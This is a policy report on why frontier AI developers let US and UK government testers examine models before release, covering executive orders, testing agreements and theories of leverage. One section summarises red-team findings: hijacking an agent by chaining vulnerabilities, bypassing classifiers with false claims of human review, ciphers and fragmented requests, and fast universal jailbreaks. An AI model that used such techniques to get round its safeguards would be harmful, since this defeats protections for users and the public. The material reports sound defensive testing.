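# Why frontier AI companies comply with government requests for access to models before release

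## What governments ask of AI developers before a release, and what the law requires

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Before releasing a new model, they often let government specialists test it, a practice usually called pre-release access. The main testers are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain. They look for dangerous capabilities, especially skill at breaking into computer systems. They hope to find these early enough for the developer to strengthen the model's safeguards and for the owners of vulnerable systems to repair them.

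American law does not require developers to give the government access to models before release. On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most cyber-capable models. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and the order sets no penalty for declining. The main developers still grant access. Google said on July 21 that the government had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before the launch, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Officials had not yet finished writing the rules for such access.

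AI companies give officials access to valuable models before release, even though the officials cannot require it. The companies may depend on the government and fear the consequences of refusing, they may expect to benefit from cooperating, or they may simply want someone to test the models. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what governments ask for and what legal consequences a company could face for refusing.

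### Five kinds of request

Governments ask to test a model before release. They also ask developers to delay or limit a launch, withdraw a model already on sale, withhold one from a third party, or change the terms on which the government may use one. A company may agree to one request and refuse another, so it means little to call it compliant without naming the request.

A test is usually the least burdensome request for a developer to grant. The developer gives up some staff time and some secrecy, but it can still launch on its chosen date if it has planned for the tests. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that participants might face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and results from red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its faults).

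A developer that delays or limits a launch loses sales and gives rivals time to catch up. In the main American case, OpenAI worked closely with the administration before releasing GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026. Withdrawing a model after release is worse, because customers have already built it into their work. In June 2026 the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, as Forlini recounted.

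The clearest example of a government asking developers to withhold models from a third party concerns Britain. The Greek outlet Enikos, in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said that these were American companies and that the policy covered every new frontier model. Anthropic appears to have complied, since UK AISI did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company had released only to a group of US organisations. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but that is weak evidence that OpenAI refused, because the company could have satisfied the White House by letting the US government test the model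 first.

Requests about the government's own use of a model concern contract terms and can arise long after a launch. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is of this type. In a Pentagon filing in that dispute, reported by Axios' *AI+ Government*, undersecretary Emil Michael discussed the security risk from AI companies' foreign employees. He wrote that the assurances of other laboratories' leaders, and their "consistently responsible and trustworthy behavior" in work with the Pentagon, reduced the risk in their case, but that Anthropic's case was different. This is one side's argument, but it indicates that at least one senior official considered a company's past conduct towards the Pentagon when assessing the security risk it posed.

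### How CAISI gets to test a model

CAISI works through written agreements with individual developers. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, under President Biden. The Congressional Research Service says these agreements would give NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Trump administration kept the agreements. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated both to reflect the new administration's priorities and then signed agreements with three more developers.

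The three new agreements date from May 5, 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), they cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards, and joint research on capabilities and security. Developers may supply a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. A commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, and a tester who gets only refusals learns little beyond how the safeguards work. However, a model without safeguards is far more sensitive for a company to share.

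CAISI has carried out at least 40 evaluations, but the public can learn little about them. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, and in November 2026 AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Much of the evidence that companies comply therefore consists of signed agreements. Outsiders can rarely see whether a test led a developer to change or postpone a model.

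Meta is not among the five developers named in the announcements of August 2024 and May 2026 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI). It is unclear whether Meta has signed an agreement since May. It has sent people to White House meetings on testing and signed a later safety accord, but neither commits it to giving CAISI a model.

The centre is weak. AP put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and two former officials told AP that its staff now report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that politics will influence its findings.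 An office this small is unlikely to frighten a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so if fear explains why companies comply, they must fear some other part of the government.

### The order of June 2

Executive Order 14409 shifted influence from CAISI towards the security agencies. It introduced the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold, and directed officials to develop classified tests of those capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cyber defence agency CISA and others. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has a consulting role through the director of NIST.

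The order describes a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. The developer could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. Finally, the developer could work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for instance, can find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

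According to the order's text in the Federal Register, the window lasts up to 30 days and ends on the date the developer plans to release the model to *other trusted partners*. Press accounts usually describe it as 30 days before public release. If the government takes the full 30 days and the partners then receive the model three weeks before it goes on general sale, about seven weeks pass between the handover to the government and the public launch. The order sets no minimum, so the window can be shorter.

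A developer that accepts the framework's terms on choosing trusted partners lets officials help decide who may use its best product first, and those early customers bring in revenue. The request to test a model therefore comes with something close to a request to limit its launch.

The final order was milder for the industry than an earlier draft, which had set the window at 90 days. Trump called off a signing ceremony planned for May 21, which several companies had expected their executives to attend, because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to do nothing that would "get in the way of that lead". He later signed a revised version without a ceremony. PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, which reports his remark, suggests that a longer window might have looked too burdensome for a fast-moving and competitive industry. The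 law firm Linklaters, in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, also judged the final order friendlier to industry than the leaked drafts. This is slight evidence against the view that the government simply dictated terms, since it softened them before any company had to accept or refuse.

The order also gives developers little protection. Under section 5(c), it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. A company whose model leaked from a government facility could not sue based on the order's confidentiality language and would have to rely on a contract or another law. The Congressional Research Service raised the concern that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would attract attackers. It also noted that the voluntary design could fail if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered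 models too narrowly, or 30 days was too short to find the risks.

### The August framework and the September accord

The order gave officials 60 days to write the framework. On August 3 a White House official said it was "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The administration then declined to publish the framework. The order makes the cyber tests classified, and the threshold for a covered model is also secret, but the order does not classify the framework itself. The official said the administration does not share a document with everyone just because it is unclassified.

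The public knows of the contents only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which drew on several people briefed on the August 4 White House meetings, reported that a covered model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The last two criteria are not clearly defined. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs, and the developer's own employees would have limited access to it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that companies were to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible and that a mixed group of administration officials would run the review.

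If these accounts are right, complying with the framework involves considerably more than letting the government examine a model. Developers use their unreleased models in their own work, so restricting staff access for a month would slow the company down. Starting the review only when the model is nearly ready also leaves less time to run the tests alongside other work.

The framework does not cover open-weight models, whose numerical parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run them. A developer can therefore avoid the review by releasing its model that way. Nolan found that some people in the industry expected the exemption to help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval. If the second group is right, passing the review has commercial value.

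Nolan wrote that those at the White House meeting agreed to the August framework. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Both can be true, since executives may agree verbally without signing anything. But no public document commits any company to the framework, so citing the meeting as proof of compliance calls for caution.

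Efforts to make the framework's text public have had modest success. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies, complaining that the government had shared "almost no details" about who takes part in the reviews or what legal authority supports them, as TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reported. The government had produced 132 pages of records by mid-September. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who received a copy, described the framework as "very partly" revealed (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

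On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed another document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Under the accord, each company should have internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees all of this, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duty, appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that the companies were already taking some of the measures or had promised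 to.

None of the four layers involves giving the government a model. A company could comply fully with the accord without giving CAISI or the NSA access to an unreleased model, although people often discuss the accord together with pre-release testing.

The accord has had deadlines since December 3, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories. According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), the companies are to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim to" have the board committees meet to review compliance. The statement, as reported, mentions no consequence for missing a deadline.

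The same companies do not appear in all three arrangements:

| Company | Testing agreement with CAISI, as announced by May 2026 | Named among those at the August 4 meeting | Signed the September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes (2024, renegotiated) | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes (2024, renegotiated) | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes (2026) | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes (2026) | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes (2026) | No | Yes |
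| Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |

xAI may have attended the August meeting, since press reports named only some of the companies present. Nvidia is chiefly a maker of chips.

### What the law compels

No federal statute requires a developer to submit a general-purpose model for testing before release. In a July 2026 review, the Congressional Research Service presented such a requirement as an option for Congress. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest, imposing testing and reporting requirements on developers, but President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office. Several proposals would go further, including the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would mandate evaluation of certain models before deployment, and the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would give oversight to a civilian agency.

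Some states have gone further than Congress. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models (Pillsbury, 2026) that broadly require large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The laws do not require anyone to let a government test a model before launch. Even these duties are under federal pressure. Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed federal agencies to challenge state AI rules, and a draft federal bill would temporarily suspend some of them.

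The changes reported since October 2026 are administrative and concern the dates for the accord and CAISI's new name and informal reporting line. None of them requires developers to give the government access to models before release.

Refusing a test can still be risky for a company because the government, though it has no power to compel one, has other powers it can use against a company or a model. The Commerce Department can issue an export-control directive, which prohibits providing a product to foreign persons without a licence. The Pentagon can designate a company a supply-chain risk, a measure that bars it from defence work and had previously been aimed at foreign adversaries. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider the suspension of Anthropic's model alongside the voluntary order, and the effect on "industry compliance".

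Lawyers and commentators drew the same connection. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) is subtitled "A Voluntary Framework with Mandatory Implications". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, spoke of a "de facto licensing regime". That is probably an overstatement, because under a licensing regime a company knows that it may not sell without a licence, whereas here it has to guess what will happen if it declines a request. How much this uncertainty influences a company depends on what it needs from the government.

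A government may be a customer, so a developer that falls out of favour with it could lose business. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

A government may also control access to computing power, because officials can ease or obstruct the supply of the chips, electricity and data centre sites that developers need. A developer may also face pressure from the companies that supply its chips, data centres or cloud capacity, if they want to stay on good terms with the same officials.

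Finally, a government may act as a regulator, using existing powers or new rules to restrict what a developer sells. A company might then agree to a voluntary test to avoid an export-control directive this month or a licensing law in a few years.

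## The view that companies comply because they depend on the government

Many people who follow American AI policy think that developers have little real choice. On this view, a company lets officials test a model, or delays a launch, because the government could badly hurt it for refusing. The request needs no legal force, because a company that expects officials to use their other powers against it will treat the request almost as an order.

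### The charge of de facto licensing

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made this argument in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). He wrote that the June 2 order claimed to create a voluntary testing programme but established a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". He thought he was proved right later that month, when the government took Anthropic's Fable model away from the public and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. Ball objected in particular to the absence of rules, writing that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved and that the administration itself did not seem to know.

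Ball had an interest in the matter. A week earlier, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) had reported that he was taking a job at OpenAI. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, he stressed that the essay gave his own views, and he objected to the administration's method but accepted that the catastrophic risks were real and that the administration was not wrong about the general direction.

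Critics with different politics reached similar conclusions. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, described the export controls on Anthropic's models as an implicit threat to every future frontier model. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) warned that an approval system modelled on drug regulation would probably punish companies that were out of political favour. The policy analyst Neil Chilson, quoted by the Al Habtoor Research Centre, said the government should not "hang a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head". Their agreement suggests that the charge is not merely partisan, but it adds little evidence because these critics were mostly interpreting the events of the same few weeks.

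The bluntest statement of this view comes from an unnamed person quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*: "Companies will not screw with the White House." That was a prediction, and the speaker did not claim to know what any company's board was thinking. An administration official was more informative, telling Axios that any model at or above the level of Anthropic's Mythos would need to go through the administration. Developers who believed that had reason to expect trouble if they launched such a model without asking.

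The Center for American Progress went further, saying OpenAI had certainly taken note of how Anthropic was treated before it agreed to limit GPT-5.6. That is very likely, but OpenAI may also have had other reasons for agreeing, and the think tank offered no evidence from inside the company.

Companies can face pressure to comply without any threat because, as Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, "the incentives do the coercing." The cyber benchmark is secret, so a developer can find out whether its model counts as covered only by approaching officials. Officials also have a say in choosing trusted partners, which makes participation commercially useful. By July, both Anthropic and OpenAI needed the government's approval for their partner lists, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House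 still called participation voluntary, but the people who had spoken to CNBC disagreed.

### How dependence becomes leverage

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's resource dependence theory, set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), offers one explanation for why a company would give way to a body that cannot formally command it. Whoever controls something an organisation needs but cannot produce itself, such as money, materials or permissions, gains influence over that organisation. The influence is greater when the resource matters more to the organisation, when the supplier has more discretion over who receives it, and when there are fewer other places to get it.

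The amount of money a company receives from the government can therefore be a poor guide to its dependence. Suppose a developer earns a small share of its revenue from federal contracts and most of the rest from businesses around the world. It could survive losing the contracts, but it would find it much harder to survive losing permission to serve foreign customers, which only the government can give. The theory also explains why a company might grant requests from an office as weak as CAISI, because the same government controls export licences.

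Hold-up theory adds that bargaining power can shift after someone makes an investment that is worth much less in any other use. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press whose owner leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 of fixed cost and $1,500 of operating cost. Another publisher would pay at most $3,500. Before the press is installed, the first publisher has to offer the full $5,500 to get it. Afterward, the publisher can find an excuse to pay little more than $3,500, capturing up to $2,000 a day, and the owner will accept because the other publisher would pay less.

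A developer that has just finished training a model is in a similar position to the owner of the press. It has already spent the money, so it is better off selling the model on poor terms than not selling it. Its position also gets worse each day it waits. Ball explained, in a passage of his essay that Willison (2026) reproduced, that developers recover much of the training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Klein and colleagues had noticed that even someone with an enforceable contract can lose out this way, because the other side can bargain effectively by threatening a delay while the courts decide. A developer could therefore lose the months when its model was most valuable even if it was right about the law.

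The opportunist in the press example is a customer, but economists have long applied the same reasoning to governments. Shotts (2015) treated political risk as a hold-up problem, in which a government changes taxes, intellectual property protection or regulation after a company has invested. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telephone regulation in five countries and examined how political institutions affect the scope for "administrative expropriation". The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that an administration can extract concessions from an AI company if the government is the only obstacle between a model and its revenue.

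The comparison is weak in one respect, because Klein and colleagues defined opportunism as an unexpected failure to honour a contract, and the government never contracted to let developers sell their models freely. The June order comes closest to a promise where it disclaims any licensing requirement, but it gives nobody a right to enforce that disclaimer. A company that invested billions believing officials would not interfere was relying on their restraint.

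### Agreements made under threat

A government can also threaten to pass a stricter rule. Economists have studied this most closely in environmental policy. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator that offers a polluter a voluntary agreement while legislation remains possible. An agreement can be cheaper than a law because it lets the firm choose how to cut pollution. They found that with a single firm, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides. The firm offers little if legislation is improbable, and more as it becomes more likely.

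The result is less secure with several firms, because each would like the others to make the concessions that prevent legislation. This free-riding can stop any agreement from forming. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some firms in an industry still had reason to join. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argued that governments may use voluntary agreements as weak substitutes when political opposition rules out anything stronger, and that firms then join for modest help and good publicity.

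Both accounts could apply to American AI policy. Reddy cited an assessment by the Council on Foreign Relations that developers would probably take part "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later". But Congress had passed no testing requirement, and the president had disavowed licensing. Lyon's account would fit quite well if legislation had been the only threat. Officials can, however, aim an export-control directive at the one company that refused. Its competitors' compliance would not protect that company, so the free-rider problem largely disappears.

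Officials do not always have legal authority for such threats, and some scholars think this can be acceptable. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, argued that threats are sometimes better than rules when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear. A rule based on poor information may last for years. If the agency does nothing, the industry settles its habits without public influence. The agency can issue a warning quickly and withdraw it later.

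Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, thought regulating by threat was dangerous. He argued that an agency that lacks facts does not have to choose between making a threat and staying silent, because it can investigate, hold workshops or use existing emergency procedures. He also argued that an official who knows too little to write a good rule knows too little to make a good threat. Brito compared the method to a protection racket, in which a gangster hints that a shop might be damaged, and the other owners pay after one shop has burned down.

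He also used one of Wu's own examples, the Federal Communications Commission, against him. In 2004 its chairman, Michael Powell, gave a speech telling internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", though no rule then required them to. The commission later investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. Within a month the company agreed to follow the principles and paid $15,000, without admitting wrongdoing. In 2010 Comcast, which was large enough to fight the commission, won a federal appeals court ruling that the commission lacked authority over Comcast's internet service. Madison River had therefore settled an investigation that rested on powers the commission probably did not have.

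Wu and Brito disagreed about whether officials should make threats, but they agreed that threats change what companies do. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, collected research from many industries that supports this point. To gauge how much of this pressure the public can see, he examined 92 events from 2021 that a federal trial court had listed in a lawsuit over the Biden administration's dealings with social media companies. By his count, 67 were emails, calls or meetings, which outsiders learned about only because the litigation forced disclosure.

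The dependence view is hard to test if most threats are private. The lack of a visible threat before a company complied is then only weak evidence against it, but someone who holds the view can also explain any act of compliance by a threat that nobody saw. The view has to be stated more precisely before evidence can count against it.

### When complying is the cheaper choice

A simple decision rule provides one. A company that cares only about money complies with a request when

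C ≤ B + pL

Here C is the cost of complying, B is the benefit of cooperating, L is the loss from a sanction, and p is the *added* chance of that sanction if the company refuses. If officials are just as likely to punish a company that cooperates as one that refuses, p is zero and fear of the sanction gives the company no reason to comply, however severe the sanction is.

In a hypothetical case, a new model earns $50 million a day, and officials ask for a 14-day limited release that would forgo 80% of that revenue. Complying would cost 0.8 × 14 × $50 million, or $560 million. The example assumes that cooperation brings no benefit (B = 0) and that the likely sanction is an 18-day ban, which would cost $900 million. The company should then comply only if refusing raises the chance of a ban by more than 62 percentage points ($560 million divided by $900 million), so many companies would risk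 refusing.

Now suppose the sanction also ends contracts and scares away business partners, for a total loss of $5 billion. An added risk of just over 11% is then enough to justify complying, because the government can do far more damage if it acts, even though it is not much more likely to do so.

Courts can reduce L by lifting a ban early. If there is an even chance that a judge lifts the 18-day ban after six days, the expected loss falls from $900 million to $600 million, and the company should refuse unless the added risk exceeds 93%. If a judge were certain to lift the ban within 11 days, the ban would cost less than the limited release, and the company should refuse even if it knew the ban was coming.

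| Invented case | Cost of complying | Expected loss from the sanction | Added risk at which complying pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day limited release, threat of an 18-day ban | $560m | $900m | 62% |
| The same, with an even chance of court relief after six days | $560m | $600m | 93% |
| The same request, with contracts and partners also at risk | $560m | $5bn | 11% |
| A test costing $10m, threat of an 18-day ban | $10m | $900m | 1% |

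The last row shows why a company's agreement to a test is weak evidence for any theory of motive. When a request burdens a company so little, a slight fear of punishment or a slight benefit is enough to make it comply. A company's response to a request that burdens it heavily is stronger evidence of its motive.

In the first case, the threshold does not depend on the model's daily revenue. If the model earned $500 million a day instead of $50 million, the limited release and the ban would both cost ten times as much, and the threshold would still be 62%. A more valuable model therefore does not by itself make a company easier to pressure. A sanction that also affects other parts of the business does lower the threshold.

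Companies may find it hard to get prompt relief in court. They can ask a judge to suspend a formal order, but not a hint made in a phone call. Brito cited warning letters from the US drug regulator, which recipients struggled to challenge because the agency argued that the dispute was not yet ripe for review. A legal victory may also come too late to repair the damage, because a court that restores a contract still cannot make nervous customers come back.

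The rule treats each request as if it were the last, so it may understate the drawbacks of complying. A company that gives way once may get a more demanding request next time, which is a reason to resist early. C should therefore include the later concessions that the first one makes more likely.

No one knows p either, so companies have to guess it from what has happened to others. A single visible punishment can therefore influence a whole industry. The lack of standards that Ball complained about can make a company more or less likely to comply. A cautious company may do more than officials ask because it cannot tell what would put it at risk. But if it also doubts that cooperation will protect it, the *added* risk from refusing is smaller, and it has less reason to comply.

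### The government's own dependence

Companies and the government depend on each other, and a government threat is not credible if carrying it out would hurt the government as much as the company. Klein and colleagues made this point about mutual dependence with the example of a printing press owner who prints for a newspaper publisher. The owner can threaten to stop the press, and a publisher with no other printer available would lose heavily even from a short interruption.

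The American government needs the developers in several ways. Its security agencies want the best models for their own use, and the president has said he wants to protect the country's lead over China. Ball noted that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had called data centre construction essential to the American economy. Those data centres make financial sense only if developers can sell to most of the world. According to SmarterX, Ball thought the restrictions would break the industry within three to six months. An administration that believed him could hardly keep them in place for long, and a developer that knew this might refuse to comply and expect the government to back down. Reddy also considered whether a laboratory might bet that the government would not escalate, but he thought it unlikely after what had happened to Anthropic.

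The objection is convincing when the government threatens the whole industry, but weaker when it threatens one company, because the government needs capable American developers more than it needs any particular one. If it bans one company's model for a few weeks, customers can switch to a competitor, and much of the economic harm falls on the company that refused. Competitors gain from the ban, so they have little reason to join a common refusal. The banned company loses revenue from the first day, whereas damage to the country's technological lead would build up slowly.

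A developer with a clear technical lead is in a stronger position. Officials told Axios that they did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The capability that made Mythos worrying also made it hard to replace, so a ban would deprive the government and its contractors of something no competitor could supply. On the dependence view, such a company should be able to bargain for better terms or an early end to a sanction, though it may not be able to prevent one.

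### What the view predicts

If companies comply because they depend on the government, those with the most to lose from displeasing it should comply sooner and with more burdensome requests. The losses that matter are those a company could not make up elsewhere. A developer with small federal contracts may therefore be more dependent than it appears from its accounts if it badly needs export permission or the goodwill of a few suppliers of computing power.

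If this view is right, the same company should also respond differently to different governments. It should often refuse a burdensome request from a country that buys little from it and cannot block its sales, even if it has accepted an American request with the same purpose. If it accepted both, fear would be a hard way to explain its behavior. Refusals should become more common after a court quickly suspends a sanction, and less common after the government visibly punishes someone.

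Hold-up theory also makes a longer-term prediction. Klein and colleagues expected people who fear being trapped to spend money on avoiding it, for instance by keeping standby facilities or making investments they could put to other uses. Developers that comply out of fear should therefore be trying to depend less on the government by spreading their customers and computing power across more countries and suppliers. Developers that comply willingly would have little reason to spend money on this.

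## The view that companies comply because cooperation pays

A company with nothing to fear from the government might still let it test a model. Under the decision rule, if refusing adds no risk of a sanction, the company should agree whenever the benefit of cooperating (B) is at least as large as the burden (C). People who hold this view think that, for testing at least, B is often large and C small. The benefits can include useful findings. When NIST announced the first agreements in 2024, it said its testers planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on how to make their models safer.

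### What the testers found

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two new vulnerabilities, which they at first thought useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. They then combined the vulnerabilities with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computers the agent had access to in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

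UK AISI spent longer on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, working from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. It submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to change its products and retrain its classifiers, the models that screen conversations for forbidden content. Several configuration faults would have let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards on many different forbidden requests), and its attempts set off many warnings.

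Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar case. Government testers got past early versions of Anthropic's classifiers by, for example, falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the exchange. They also disguised requests with ciphers and split harmful text into harmless-looking fragments. One attack exposed a weakness so basic that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching the single fault.

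More recent tests have made the developers look worse. The Decoder reported that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanies the model, that UK AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the ones UK AISI reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

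Most of this evidence comes from companies that want credit for cooperating and agencies that want to show they are useful. NIST (2025) and the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mostly refer readers to the two companies' posts rather than giving their own accounts. The unfavourable results are easier to believe, because a company has little to gain from admitting that outsiders broke its safeguards in hours.

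### What a government can add

Developers can also hire private testers, so government testing is valuable to them only if it finds something those testers miss. Four private organisations tested GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month. They saw much of the same internal information as UK AISI, including the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, and OpenAI said it had dealt with all their findings before launch. UK AISI still found jailbreaks in every round. OpenAI did not say how far the two sets of findings overlapped, but a skilled government team probably found some problems that the private testers missed.

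Most of the published findings required skill at attacking AI systems and unusually deep access. Private companies can have both, so these findings did not necessarily depend on secret knowledge. For example, Irregular, a private security laboratory, tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability in detail for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6.

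Knowledge about nuclear weapons is a better example of something only a government can offer. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, on a classifier that detects attempts to misuse Claude for nuclear purposes. Anthropic has deployed it on Claude's traffic. A developer acting alone would struggle to know which questions are concerning, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

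CAISI can now test models in classified settings under its newer agreements, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Representative Josh Gottheimer argued that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the bill he was promoting, which would make reviews mandatory. But some organisations outside federal agencies also have clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the government's tests. These centres already do cybersecurity work for the agencies involved.

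Secrecy can also make a test less useful to the developer, because its engineers can fix a flaw only if officials are able to tell them enough about it.

### Customers, standards and state laws

OpenAI claimed that its work with the two governments had increased adoption of AI and strengthened confidence in its systems, but it gave no figures. The claim is plausible because a bank or hospital cannot easily test a frontier model itself and may trust one that government specialists have examined. Insurers have the same problem when pricing coverage for AI-related losses.

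However, customers and insurers would need to see the results, because they learn very little about a model from knowing only that it was tested. Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. If taking part is enough to reassure customers, a developer can get most of this benefit from a shallow test.

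Companies that cooperate early can also influence the standards that everyone later has to meet, and a company whose existing procedures become the standard has little to change. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents the company's work with CAISI and UK AISI as a foundation for practices that others can standardise. Outside companies already help write the government's tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISI and tried on about 30 models.

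Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that governments need their own tests, because models learn to do well on widely distributed ones. Officials can safely give developers only limited influence over these tests, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them. The main cyber test is classified, so developers don't control it.

Companies that take part learn things their competitors do not. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had still not published the August framework in September. Companies that had commented on the draft therefore knew more about the rules than companies that had never seen the text.

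Some developers also hope that a federal process will replace conflicting state rules. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued for this in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He praised the laws of California, New York and Illinois (which requires independent audits) for resembling one another, but warned that differing state laws would divert developers' resources from safety. He wanted states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems.

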